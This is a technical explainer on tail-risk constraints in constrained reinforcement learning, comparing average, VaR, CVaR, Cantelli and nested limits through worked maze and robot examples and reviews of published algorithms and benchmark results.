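Suppose every episode starts in the same state, the environment has no randomness, and the policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Every episode then has the same cost c. The mean, the VaR and CVaR at every α, every spectral measure, the entropic measure and the worst case all equal c. Limiting any of these to d therefore means requiring c ≤ d, so the same policies satisfy the average limit and the tail limits. A limit on the expected excess reduces to c ≤ d only if the designer allows no excess.

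The limits can differ as soon as any one of the three parts is random, and the policy alone is enough. In Yang and colleagues' two-step example, each move earns 1 and costs 1, and the limit d is 1.95. Nothing in the environment is random. Let P₁ be the share of episodes with one move and P₂ the share with two. The average cost is P₁ + 2P₂. Since P₁ is at most 1 − P₂, the average is at most 1 + P₂, so an average of 1.95 requires

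P₂ ≥ 0.95.

Reward equals cost in this example, so every optimal policy under the average limit has an average cost equal to the limit. Its cost therefore exceeds 1.95 in at least 95% of episodes, however it divides its randomness between the two steps.

If a CVaR limit at α = 0.1 replaces the average limit, the best policy always moves once and moves again in a share P₂ of episodes. The worst tenth of episodes has a mean cost of 1 + P₂/0.1, which is at most 1.95 when P₂ is at most 9.5%. A policy could move twice in slightly more episodes, 9.75%, by standing still in the rest, but it would earn only 0.195 on average instead of 1.095. For other risk levels, the best policy moves twice in a share 0.95α of episodes and once in the rest. This share shrinks to zero as α does, leaving a policy that moves exactly once in every episode.

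All of this risk comes from the policy's own random choices. If the designer forbids random policies, the best choice under either limit is a single move. The phrase "environmental randomness" is therefore too narrow to describe what a tail limit restricts, although McCarthy and colleagues' formal constraint also covers the agent's random choices.

However, removing the randomness after training is not always safe. A policy that moves with probability 0.975 at each step meets the average limit exactly, but if it is replaced with its most likely action, it moves twice in every episode and always incurs a cost of 2. Discouraging randomness during training is better. Soft actor-critic encourages randomness by design, and Yang and colleagues advise setting its minimum level of randomness low in safety-critical tasks, or dropping the minimum altogether.

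### Chance and ignorance

Researchers call chance in the world *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance about the world *epistemic* uncertainty. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. In the maze, whether a guard stands on the short route is aleatoric because the simulator draws it at random in each episode. Uncertainty about p, the probability that a guard appears, is epistemic because p is the same in every episode and a designer can estimate it better by watching more episodes.

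A tail limit accounts only for the randomness in the designer's model. Suppose the model sets the guard probability p to 0.5%. At α = 0.05, the short route then has a CVaR of 2 + 360 × 0.005 = 3.8, within the limit of 5. If guards actually appear in 2% of episodes, the true CVaR is 9.2. The calculation does not reveal this error because the distribution of C does not include the designer's uncertainty about p.

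Learned models can make this error consistently in one direction. Barsainyan and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two algorithms that learn a simulator of their environment and train a policy in it. In ordinary Atari Breakout, the learned simulators underestimated the variance of outcomes by about 1.3. When the researchers added random events, such as a ball bouncing off a block without destroying it, the gap rose to more than 300. These games have no separate cost signal, and most algorithms for risk-averse constrained learning use critics instead of a learned simulator. Still, a CVaR calculated from a model that underestimates variance this much would probably be too low.

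McCarthy and colleagues estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. They train several cost critics on the same experience, each from different initial weights. The range of costs that a single critic predicts represents chance, and disagreement between critics represents ignorance. They use the disagreement to encourage exploration, so they subtract it from the predicted cost, whereas a safety margin would add it. Even such a margin could fail for rare events, because if no guard appears in the training data, all the critics can agree on a cost that is too low.

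### CVaR as an adversary with a budget

CVaR does give some protection against errors in the model. Its worst-case reassignment of probabilities acts like an adversary that can make each episode at most 1/α times as likely as before. According to *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this is why optimising CVaR makes a policy robust to modelling errors.

The protection is limited, because a tail limit in the model guarantees only a limit on the mean cost in the real environment. With a modelled guard probability of 0.5% and α = 0.05, the mean cost on the short route stays within 3.8 even if guards actually appear in 10% of episodes, but one in ten episodes then has a cost of 20.

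For a tail limit to hold in reality as well as in the model, the designer has to allow for both the model's error and CVaR's reweighting of probabilities. Suppose no episode is more than k times as likely in reality as in the model. An adversary who multiplies the real probabilities by up to 1/α can then raise them to at most k/α times the modelled ones, so the real CVaR at level α cannot exceed the modelled CVaR at level α/k. If the designer fears a fourfold error, α = 0.05 becomes 0.0125. The modelled CVaR of the short route is then 2 + 18 × 0.005/0.0125 = 9.2, which equals its real CVaR at α = 0.05 when guards appear in 2% of episodes, so the route exceeds the limit, as it should.

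Robust decision processes address ignorance of the model more directly. In the definition given in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer starts from a best-guess model and considers every model whose transition probabilities lie within a distance ε of it. The agent then maximises its average reward under the worst of these models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes a version whose constraints must each hold under the worst-case transitions. These constraints still limit only average cost. If the designer knows only that p is at most 0.15, the short route's worst average cost is 4.7, so it passes a robust average limit of 5 even though up to 15% of its episodes cost 20. A constraint on the CVaR of cost under the worst plausible model would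 account for both the uncertain model and the rare high costs, and lowering α to α/k is a simple way to impose one when k is known.

Another difference is that a robust model usually lets the adversary distort every step by the full amount, while CVaR sets one limit for the whole episode. Suppose the robot makes two independent crossings, each with a 4% chance of a guard. An adversary who may multiply probabilities by 20 at each crossing can raise both chances to 80%, for an average cost of 32.8. Guards then appear at both crossings in 64% of episodes instead of 0.16%, or 400 times as often. CVaR at α = 0.05 limits the factor for the whole episode to 20, which gives an average cost of about 22.6. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) shows that applying CVaR afresh at every step gives an equation of the same form as the one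 for a robust decision process.

No budget helps against an outcome that has zero probability in the model, since any multiple of zero is zero. If a simulator contains no guards, the short route's CVaR is 2 at every α. Some robust models avoid this problem, such as those based on total variation distance, which measures how much probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The set of models within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the best guess includes one with a guard in 1% of episodes, even if the best guess has none. The designer still has to think of guards and give them a cost, but does not have to know that they are likely.

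### Two early algorithms

*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turned the imagined adversary into a second learning agent. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the possible next states, and the results must sum to one. Its initial budget is 1/α. After each step, the program divides the remaining budget by the multiplier of the state that occurred. Suppose the budget is 25 and a slip has probability 0.1. The adversary can multiply that probability by five, to 0.5. If the slip happens, a budget of 5 remains. If it doesn't, the budget grows to 45, because the adversary had lowered the probability of not slipping from 0.9 to 0.5.

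Godbout and colleagues used a 2015 result by Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone to prove that when neither the agent nor the adversary can improve, the agent's policy has the best possible CVaR at level α. Their proof that training reaches this point requires convex rewards and transition probabilities, an assumption they call restrictive. The adversary also needs access to the transition probabilities, which in practice requires a simulator.

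The experiment tested the method on a small grid with a strip of lava. The agent lost 0.035 points per step, gained 1 at the goal and lost 1 in the lava, and with probability 0.1 it took a random action. Ten agents were trained for up to five million steps at each of three risk levels, α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. As α decreased, the agents' paths moved away from the lava, as the exact solution does. At α = 0.04 the paths were closer to the optimal one than those of an established method, though some runs of both methods ended in poor policies. The adversary interfered most at the start, where the agent stood next to the lava. With a larger budget, it made random actions rarer in open areas and saved its budget for the stretch near the goal. The results support the theory in a small environment with known probabilities. They don't test a cost limit, because the agent maximised the CVaR of its reward.

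*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces CPPO, an algorithm that maximises average reward under the constraint that the mean reward of the worst episodes stays above a threshold. The threshold changes during training based on the worst episodes of the previous round, so it doesn't represent a fixed level of acceptable harm.

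Their theory bounds how much reward a policy can lose when the transition probabilities change. The bound multiplies 2γ/(1 − γ) by the largest total variation distance between the old and new probabilities, and by the gap between the policy's expected rewards from the best and worst states. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 198, so a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of almost twice the gap. The bound is therefore useful for explaining why a small gap is desirable, but not for predicting how much reward a particular robot will lose.

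Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method on five simulated walking and swimming tasks. The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation for CPPO and for PPO, the standard algorithm that CPPO builds on.

| Task | PPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
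| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

CPPO has the higher mean in every environment, but the difference is larger than both standard deviations only in Swimmer. Ying and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and, separately, added noise to their observations. CPPO's advantage was clearest in Swimmer and Hopper. Two weaker methods also kept a steady reward under these changes, but their rewards were low to begin with, so a steady reward alone is poor evidence of robustness.

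The adversary interpretation of CVaR can't fully explain the results with altered mass. If the simulator's physics is deterministic, a heavier robot moves to states that had zero probability under the original physics, and the adversary can't produce those transitions with any CVaR budget. The robustness that Ying and colleagues measured is therefore an empirical finding about these robots, and a designer can't derive it from α.

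### How much randomness the benchmarks contain

Many standard test environments contain little randomness. Barsainyan and colleagues describe the widely used Atari games as deterministic or nearly so, and they call the usual remedies, such as occasionally repeating the agent's previous action, narrow. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks for constrained learning, where identical actions lead to identical outcomes. To create any risk, they had to add random noise to every action in both training and evaluation.

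Costs can still vary between episodes. In both of Yang and colleagues' navigation tasks, the agent starts in a random place. One task keeps the hazards and the goal fixed, and the other moves them in every episode. In the fixed version, an agent trained with a limit of 15 on average cost had a mean cost of 14.3 over 300 test episodes. The worst 30 episodes had a mean cost of 141.8, so they accounted for about 99% of the total.

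The cause of this tail is unclear. Starting positions and the policy's own randomness may have contributed. Yang and colleagues also pooled 100 episodes from each of three training runs, so one badly trained policy could account for much of the tail. A limit on the CVaR of a single policy's cost doesn't cover this variation between training runs.

McCarthy and colleagues' maze and building-energy simulation resemble the events that motivate tail limits more closely, since a hidden guard or a power cut is outside the agent's control. Lee and colleagues' action noise is a much milder test because it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a disturbance larger than 0.2 occurs about once in 16,000 draws. An agent trained with such noise often encounters small errors in its movements but almost never a large shock.

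## How a tail limit changes the set of allowed policies

The policies that satisfy a constraint make up its feasible set, and training searches that set for the policy with the highest reward. By design, a CVaR limit has a smaller feasible set than an average limit with the same d. The set also has a different shape, so part of the theory behind Lagrange multipliers no longer applies.

### Risk in the objective or in the constraint

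A designer can encourage caution without a limit by including a risk measure in the agent's objective. In the guarded maze, the agent could maximise its average reward minus κ times the CVaR of its episode cost, where κ is a fixed weight. With a guard probability of p = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the CVaR is 20 on the short route and 4 on the long one. The agent therefore prefers the short route whenever its average reward exceeds the long route's by more than 16κ. A higher κ makes the agent more cautious, but a large enough difference in reward still outweighs the risk. A CVaR limit of 5 rules out always taking the short route, however much reward it earns.

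A risk-averse objective changes the ranking of policies, while a constraint changes which policies the agent may use. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a changed ranking. A robot tries to divide its time evenly among three rooms, but the passage to one of them may damage it beyond repair. One policy attempts the passage, and another moves between the two safe rooms. On the entropic measure, the first policy scores better when β is small and the second scores better when β is large, but the robot may use either policy at every β.

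Ahmad, Ramzan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Risk-Averse and Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robust Decision-Making in High-Stakes Scenarios*, combine a spectral risk measure in the objective with limits on average cost. Those limits allow the same policies as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning. If the objective measures the risk of low reward, the agent in the maze still takes the short route. The guard affects only the cost, so the short route earns more with or without him, and its average cost of 3.8 is within the limit.

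### How the feasible sets nest

At α = 1, the CVaR is the mean, so a CVaR limit is the same as a limit on the average. As α falls, the CVaR averages over a smaller share of the worst episodes, so it can only rise or stay the same. A policy that meets a CVaR limit at α = 0.05 therefore meets the same limit at every larger α, including 1. With the limit fixed, lowering α can remove policies from the feasible set but cannot add any.

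McCarthy and colleagues write that risk aversion reduces the set of feasible policies. This is true of CVaR but not always of VaR. Lowering α shrinks the VaR set too, but that set can still include policies that the average limit rules out, as the example of the guard who costs 200 showed.

Tangri and Calliess use a stricter condition, based on Cantelli's inequality. The inequality bounds the chance of a high cost using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the episode cost:

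P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²), for any x > 0.

Setting x = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives, after rearranging,

μ + σ√(1/α − 1) ≤ d.

At α = 0.05 the square root is about 4.36, so the mean μ must be at least that many standard deviations below the limit d. Tangri and Calliess square the condition, which loses the sign of d − μ, so they also require μ ≤ d. Without this requirement, a policy whose cost is always 10 would pass a limit of 5.

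For the same d and α, Tangri and Calliess show that every policy in the Cantelli set is in the CVaR set, and every policy in the CVaR set is in the VaR set. They rely on earlier results about the worst distribution with a given mean and variance, but a short argument also works for the step from Cantelli to CVaR. Let W equal 1/α in the worst share α of episodes and 0 in the others. W has mean 1 and standard deviation √(1/α − 1), and the CVaR is the mean of W times C. The CVaR therefore exceeds μ by the covariance of W and C, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. It follows that

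CVaR_α(C) ≤ μ + σ√(1/α − 1),

so any policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR limit.

The nesting holds only if d and α are the same throughout. For example, with the same α and p = 0.10, a CVaR limit of 20 allows an agent to take the short route every time, but a VaR limit of 5 does not.

### How often the agent may take the short route

Suppose the agent takes the short route in a share q of episodes and the long route in the rest, still with p = 0.10, d = 5 and α = 0.05. An episode then costs 20 with probability 0.1q, 2 with probability 0.9q, and 4 with probability 1 − q. Each limit allows a different range of q:

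- **Average.** The mean cost is 3.8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 0.2q. This is below 5 for every q, so the agent may always take the short route.
- **VaR.** Only episodes with a guard exceed 5. Their probability of 0.1q must be at most 0.05, so q can be at most 50%.
- **CVaR.** When q is at most 50%, the worst 5% of episodes include all those with a guard, and long-route episodes at a cost of 4 make up the rest. The CVaR is [20 × 0.1q + 4(0.05 − 0.1q)] / 0.05 = 4 + 32q. This is at most 5 when q is at most 1/32, or about 3.1%.
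- **Cantelli.** The mean is 4 − 0.2q and the variance is 29.2q − 0.04q². The squared condition is 19(29.2q − 0.04q²) ≤ (1 + 0.2q)², which holds up to q ≈ 0.18%.

The same calculation at other risk levels gives the largest permitted share of short-route episodes:

| Risk level α | VaR | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 6.3% | 0.38% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.18% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.63% | 0.035% |

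Because the short route earns more reward, the best policy under each limit uses it as often as the limit allows. At α = 0.05, the agent meets a guard in one episode in 10 under the average limit, one in 20 under VaR, one in 320 under CVaR, and about one in 5,500 under Cantelli. A CVaR limit of 5 therefore still lets the agent take a route whose CVaR is 20, but only rarely. Forbidding random actions wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because McCarthy and colleagues start the agent in a random place, and the policy could still take the short route from a few starting points.

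If a guard costs 200 instead of 20, the average limit allows the short route in 5.6% of episodes and the CVaR limit in 0.26%. The VaR limit still allows it in 50% of episodes, which results in an average cost of 12.9.

The Cantelli condition is so strict because it must hold for the worst distribution with the same mean and variance, and the actual distribution is usually less extreme. It excludes an agent that takes the short route in 1% of episodes, even though that agent violates the limit in only 0.1% of all episodes, a fiftieth of the allowed rate α.

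Tangri and Calliess found a similar gap when they trained 30 agents on each of three simulated tasks with α = 0.02. They trained the agents to meet the Cantelli condition, which is stricter than the VaR limit. On two of the tasks, moving a four-legged robot on a limited battery and steering around hazards, all 60 agents failed the Cantelli condition on average over the second half of training. Even so, 56 of them met the VaR limit by keeping their violation probability within 2%, and the average probabilities for the two tasks were 0.2% and 1.1%. On the third task, a small icy grid, 22 of the 30 agents met the Cantelli condition.

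### Mixing allowed policies

If two policies each meet an average limit, an agent that chooses between them by coin toss at the start of each episode also meets it. However, such an agent can exceed a CVaR limit that both policies meet.

Take α = 0.1 and d = 5. One policy always costs 5, so its CVaR is 5. Another costs 50 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 50)/0.1, which is also 5. An even mixture costs 50 in 0.5% of episodes, 5 in 50%, and nothing in the remaining 49.5%. Its worst 10% consists of the 0.5% that cost 50 and another 9.5% that cost 5, so its CVaR is

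(0.005 × 50 + 0.095 × 5) / 0.1 = 7.25.

Each policy on its own satisfies the limit, but the mixture exceeds it by 45%. When the agent uses only the risky policy, episodes with zero cost make up nine-tenths of the tail. In the mixture, episodes with a cost of 5 replace them.

The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev shows why the feasible set need not be convex. For a fixed threshold η, the expression η + E[(C − η)⁺]/α is a constant plus an average, so its value for a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of its values for each. If both policies satisfy the bound, meaning they keep the expression at or below d, then so does any mixture of them. The policies that satisfy the bound at a given η therefore form a convex set, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members. A policy meets the CVaR limit if it satisfies the bound for at least one η, so the feasible set is the union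 of these convex sets over all η. A union of convex sets need not be convex. In the example, the policy whose cost is always 5 satisfies the bound only at η = 5, and the risky policy satisfies it only at η = 0.

If costs are never negative, mixing allowed policies can't raise the CVaR above twice the limit. Under a CVaR limit of d, at most a share α of episodes cost more than d, and together they contribute at most αd to the mean cost. At η = d, the expression is therefore at most 2d for every allowed policy, and hence for every mixture of them.

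This is consistent with CVaR's reputation in finance for rewarding diversification, because an investor who diversifies holds half of each asset at once. If an agent could incur half the cost of each policy in every episode, its cost would be 27.5 in 1% of episodes and 2.5 in the rest, and its CVaR would be exactly 5. But a robot usually can't take half of each route. It has to choose one, and choosing by coin toss adds risk instead of spreading it.

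The maze's feasible set also has a gap when the risk level is mild. At p = 0.10, d = 5 and α = 0.6, the agent may take the short route in up to 37.5% of episodes or in all of them, but not at rates in between. An agent that starts on the long route and gradually takes the short one more often reaches the edge of the gap at 37.5%. Always taking the short route earns more, but the agent would have to break the limit to get there gradually.

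Whether a limit permits mixing depends on whether it amounts to a single limit on an average:

| Limit | Equivalent limit on an average | Mixtures of allowed policies always allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ d | yes |
| VaR | P(C > d) ≤ α | yes |
| Expected excess of at most m | E[(C − d)⁺] ≤ m | yes |
| Entropic measure | E[e^{βC}] ≤ e^{βd} | yes |
| Worst case | P(C > d) = 0 | yes |
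| CVaR | none | no |
| Cantelli | none | no |

The feasible set is convex under a VaR limit but generally not under a CVaR limit, even though CVaR is the coherent measure of the two. Coherence concerns adding costs within the same episode, so it doesn't guarantee anything about choosing between policies at random. The Cantelli condition is especially restrictive for mixtures. At d = 5, it is satisfied by a policy whose cost is always 5 and by another whose cost is always 0. An even mixture of them never has a cost above 5, but its mean and standard deviation are both 2.5, so at α = 0.05 the left-hand side of the condition is 13.4, which exceeds d.

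### What this means for the Lagrange multiplier

An average limit can be checked from a policy's occupancy alone, which is the share of time, discounted like the costs, that the agent spends in each combination of state and action. Average cost is proportional to the sum of each combination's cost times its occupancy, so finding the policy with the lowest average cost is a linear programme, as Santos and colleagues note. Standard software can solve it exactly when there are few states and actions. An average limit adds one linear inequality. *Double Duality* (2024) shows that drawing a policy at random at the start and following it throughout gives the average of the policies' occupancies, and uses this to prove that its constrained problem is convex.

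Policies with the same occupancy can have different CVaRs. Suppose an agent has two steps and incurs a cost of 1 each time it moves. One policy moves exactly once, at a step chosen by a coin toss. A second policy tosses a coin at the start and then moves either twice or not at all. Both move with probability one half at each step, so they have the same occupancy and the same mean cost of 1. The first policy always costs 1, while the second costs 2 in half of its episodes, so at α = 0.1 their CVaRs are 1 and 2. A linear programme over these occupancies can't distinguish the two policies. Adding the cost so far to the state gives the agent the memory it needs to follow such policies and restores a linear programme for each fixed η, though not for all η together.

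Convexity also supports using a multiplier, because a convex problem has zero duality gap if some policy strictly satisfies the limit. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) extends this argument to limits on average cost under the worst plausible model. It makes the problem convex by defining the value of a mixture of policies as the weighted average of their individual values.

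With a CVaR limit, the argument already fails in the maze at p = 0.10 and α = 0.05. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the CVaR. As the probability q of taking the short route rises from 0 to 50%, the CVaR rises from 4 to 20. It then stays at 20, because the agent already meets guards in all of the worst 5% of episodes. Beyond that point, taking the short route more often increases the reward without increasing the penalty. The agent therefore does best by always taking the short route when λ is below Δ/16 and always taking the long route when λ is above it. No value of λ makes the agent choose the correct share of 1/32.

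Oscillating between the routes doesn't solve this either. While the agent takes the short route, its CVaR is 15 above the limit and λ rises. While it takes the long route, its CVaR is 1 below the limit and λ falls. If the agent responds to λ immediately, these changes cancel when it takes the short route in one update out of sixteen, which is twice the permitted share. Pooling the episodes from all the updates then gives a CVaR of 4 + 32/16 = 6, which is above the limit, even though the CVaR averages exactly 5 across updates and the multiplier appears to have settled correctly. The multiplier calculation also predicts Δ/16 more reward than the long route, although the best allowed policy earns only Δ/32 more.

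Fixing η removes the problem, but the value must be chosen well. At η = 4, the expression is 4 on the long route and 36 on the short one, so λ falls at rate 1 on the long route and rises at rate 31 on the short one. These rates balance when the agent takes the short route in one update out of 32, which is the correct share. At η = 5, only the long route meets the constraint, and at η = 2, no mixture of the two routes does. Chow and colleagues avoid choosing η in advance by adjusting it together with the policy and the multiplier. This keeps the original feasible set, because any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the constraint when η equals the policy's VaR. Lee and colleagues object that nobody has shown a meaningful relation between the solutions of this relaxed problem and the original one. For their own version, they prove a zero gap only at fixed thresholds.

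Putting the risk measure in the objective leaves the feasible set convex, but that may not be enough to guarantee a zero duality gap. Ahmad and colleagues prove a zero gap for spectral objectives with average limits, without assuming that the problem is convex. An example suggests that the result needs some restriction. Suppose action A has loss 0 and cost 10, action B has loss 1 and cost 0, and the average cost may be at most 5. The agent can then choose A at most half the time, so the CVaR of its loss at α = 0.5 is at least 1. The multiplier calculation gives 0.5, so there is a gap. If the proof is correct, it must treat the agent's random choice between actions differently, for example by averaging over it instead of including it in the tail.

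### When no policy qualifies

No policy can meet a CVaR limit of d if the cost exceeds d with probability α or more whatever the agent does, as with the unavoidable bad starts described earlier. A VaR limit becomes impossible to meet only when this probability is strictly greater than α. A rarer event can also make a CVaR limit impossible to meet if it is severe enough. When costs are never negative, an unavoidable event with cost K and probability s, where s is at most α, makes the CVaR at least sK/α. At d = 5 and α = 0.05, an unavoidable event with probability 1% makes the limit impossible to meet if it costs more than 25. A limit of 5 on the average cost could still be met with that event costing up to 500, if the agent incurred no other costs.

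In many tasks the agent can stand still, so some policy always satisfies the limit, though it may be useless. Suppose a wall closes the long route in the maze, and standing still has zero cost. With p = 0.10, the agent may take the short route in every episode under the average limit. Under the CVaR limit at α = 0.05, it may take the short route in at most one episode in twelve and must stand still in the rest. If it must behave the same way in every episode, the only allowed policy is to stand still.

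Doing nothing is not always safe. In a building, for example, an inactive controller lets the temperature drift. McCarthy and colleagues set a monthly cost limit of 720 in their building task, equivalent to one degree for each of 720 time steps. Their two risk-averse methods reached average CVaRs of about 700 and 703 at α = 0.05, so the limit was achievable. These results don't show how much lower the CVaR could have been, because the agents were also trained to earn reward and had little incentive to reduce the cost further.

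The Cantelli condition can exclude every policy even when violations are impossible. Suppose each trip has a cost of 2 or 4 with equal probability, depending only on the weather. The cost never exceeds 4, but its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1, so at α = 0.05 no policy meets the condition unless the limit is at least 7.36. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that some settings with no solution under their condition still have one under VaR.

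Theoretical work often assumes that at least one policy meets the CVaR limit, as *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) does. If none does, the multiplier keeps rising, and reward has less and less effect on what the agent learns. A designer can check whether the limit is achievable by dropping the reward and training an agent only to minimise the CVaR. A result within d shows that it is, but a higher result may mean either that the limit is impossible or that the training failed. An agent that does nothing may still have had an allowed alternative. Some of McCarthy and colleagues' agents took neither route through the maze, although the long route meets every limit there.

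## Limits over a whole episode, from each state, or over single steps

The constraint "CVaR at most d" must specify the random quantity whose tail it limits. So far, that quantity has been the cost of a whole episode. Other researchers apply CVaR to the remaining cost, to the cost of a single step, or stage by stage. These versions allow different policies even with the same d and α.

### Four versions of the limit

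- **Whole episode.** CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where C is the total cost of an episode. Chow and colleagues and McCarthy and colleagues use this version.
- **Every state.** In each state that the agent visits, the CVaR of the remaining cost from that state onwards is at most d. The worst-case soft actor-critic of Yang and colleagues limits a tail of this kind.
- **Single steps.** Draw one step at random from all the steps of all episodes, and require the CVaR of its cost to be at most a limit. With discounting, the draw picks step τ with probability (1 − γ)γ^τ, so early steps count more. Lee and colleagues use this version.
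- **Nested.** Replace the random cost of the last stage with its CVaR, add the cost of the stage before, take the CVaR again, and continue back to the start: CVaR(c₀ + CVaR(c₁ + CVaR(c₂ + …))). Each inner CVaR depends on the state reached by then. Lee and colleagues cite Ruszczyński for this approach.

Two example trips show how much the versions can differ at α = 0.05. In the first, a robot passes through a door at zero cost, and in 1% of trips the door jams behind it. The next step is the last, and its cost is 20 if the door jammed and 0 otherwise. In the second, a robot makes ten crossings, each with an independent 4% chance of having a guard. A crossing has a cost of 20 with a guard and 2 without one.

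| Quantity whose CVaR is limited | Jammed door | Ten crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode cost | 4 | 58 |
| Remaining cost, from the worst state visited | 20 | 58 |
| Cost of a single step | 2 | 16.4 |
| Nested | 4 | 164 |

With d = 5, the jammed-door example satisfies the whole-episode limit but breaks the every-state limit. The whole-episode limit applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of trips, which include the 1% with a jam and another 4% that have zero cost. The zero-cost trips bring the average within the limit. Once a robot is behind the jammed door, however, its remaining cost is certain to be 20, which exceeds the limit.

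The every-state limit still applies after something has gone wrong, so it protects, for example, a passenger in a car that has started to skid. But it can be impossible to meet. If a one-in-a-million accident leads to a state where every option would exceed the limit d, no policy that can reach that state satisfies the constraint.

When every episode starts in the same state, a policy that meets the every-state limit also meets the whole-episode limit, because the remaining cost at the start is the whole cost. With random starting states, it may not, for the same reason that a mixture of two allowed policies can exceed a CVaR limit.

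The nested version is the strictest on the ten crossings. It adds up the ten CVaRs of 16.4 to get 164, as if an adversary had a fresh budget at every crossing, although the average over the worst 5% of trips is 58. Unlike a whole-episode limit, which a designer can read as a statement about the worst trips, a nested limit has no plain interpretation, and its value depends on how finely the designer divides the trip into stages.

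### Time consistency

The nested version has the advantage of being time-consistent, which whole-episode CVaR is not. A risk measure is time-consistent if a policy that is less risky than another from every possible next state is also less risky now, given equal costs so far.

Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, and α = 0.1. Policy A always incurs a cost of 5 in the left room. In the right room, it incurs a cost of 50 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Its CVaR is 5 in either room. Policy B always incurs a cost of 6 in both rooms, so A is less risky from each room. Over the whole episode, however, A has a CVaR of 7.25, as calculated earlier for the same mixture, and B has a CVaR of 6. Nested CVaR ranks A as less risky both before and after the coin toss.

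This matters for software that replans during an episode. Suppose the robot behind the jammed door can either force it, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, or wait, for no reward and no cost. A plan made at the start may include forcing the door, because the whole-episode CVaR is only 4. If the software replans after the jam with the same d and α, forcing the door has a CVaR of 20, so the new plan is to wait. The original plan satisfied the whole-episode limit, and the mistake is to reuse that limit after a jam that happens in only 1% of episodes.

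Time consistency also matters for learning, because standard algorithms calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow. This works because an average of averages is again an average. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that most risk measures applied to a whole episode lack this property, so an algorithm needs another way to divide the problem into steps.

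### Limiting single steps

The per-step limit avoids the difficulty by applying Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to the cost of one step, with an auxiliary variable t as the trial threshold. Once t is fixed, the program can replace each step's cost c with t + (c − t)⁺/α, which depends only on that step. The limit is then an ordinary limit on the average of this modified cost. Paternain and colleagues' proof of a zero duality gap therefore applies for each fixed t if some policy satisfies the modified limit strictly.

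The best t is unknown in advance. Lee and colleagues show that their multiplier method remains exact when it also searches over t, if a strictly feasible policy exists for every t in some range around the best t. A designer usually can't identify that range, so Lee and colleagues recommend a reasonable first guess and a heuristic search. Outside the range, the method gives only an approximate solution, and they leave open whether the gap vanishes without this condition.

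Their algorithm wraps around any ordinary reinforcement learning solver:

1. For the current t and λ, the solver trains a policy on the modified reward and cost.
2. The program runs episodes with that policy and estimates how the combined objective changes with t and with λ.
3. It adjusts both by a small step and returns to the solver.

Lee and colleagues prove that this process approaches a stationary point, where small changes to t no longer help, though the solver's errors limit how close it can get. Their bound on the number of rounds needed to come within ε of such a point grows as 1/ε⁸. Halving ε could therefore take 256 times as many rounds, and each round includes training a policy. They acknowledge that the method needs more computation than one with an average limit.

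They tested it in Safety-Gymnasium with PPO as the solver. In four navigation tasks, a simple robot incurred a cost of 1 at each unsafe step. The table gives means over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, PPO without a limit | Cost, per-step limit | Reward, PPO without a limit | Reward, per-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
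| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The cost fell to zero in every task. The agent lost 89% of its reward in Button and between a third and two-fifths in Circle and Goal, but its reward rose in Push. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about rare violations, since a policy that violated the limit in a quarter of episodes would still have a 6% chance of completing ten without one.

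We also can't tell from the comparison whether the tail measure produced the improvement, because the other agent had no limit. When the cost of each step is either 0 or 1, a per-step CVaR limit below 1 is equivalent to a stricter limit on the average cost. If a share f of steps is unsafe, and f is at most α, the CVaR of a single step is f/α. A limit of c below 1 therefore means f ≤ αc. At α = 0.05, a designer could impose the same constraint by limiting the average cost to c/20.

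Lee and colleagues' speed-limit tasks are a better test, because speed varies continuously and its tail is more informative than its mean. In these tasks, λ and t settled around steady values after long training, and t matched the speed the agent exceeded in its worst fraction α of steps. A per-step limit suits quantities such as speed, force or temperature, where one extreme moment causes the harm.

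A per-step limit guarantees much less about whole episodes, because it ignores how unsafe steps cluster. Suppose each episode has 100 steps. One policy takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode, while another takes none in 99% of episodes and 100 in the remaining 1%. Under both policies 1% of all steps are unsafe, so at α = 0.05 the CVaR of a single step is 0.2. The whole-episode CVaR is 1 for the steady policy and 20 for the clustered one.

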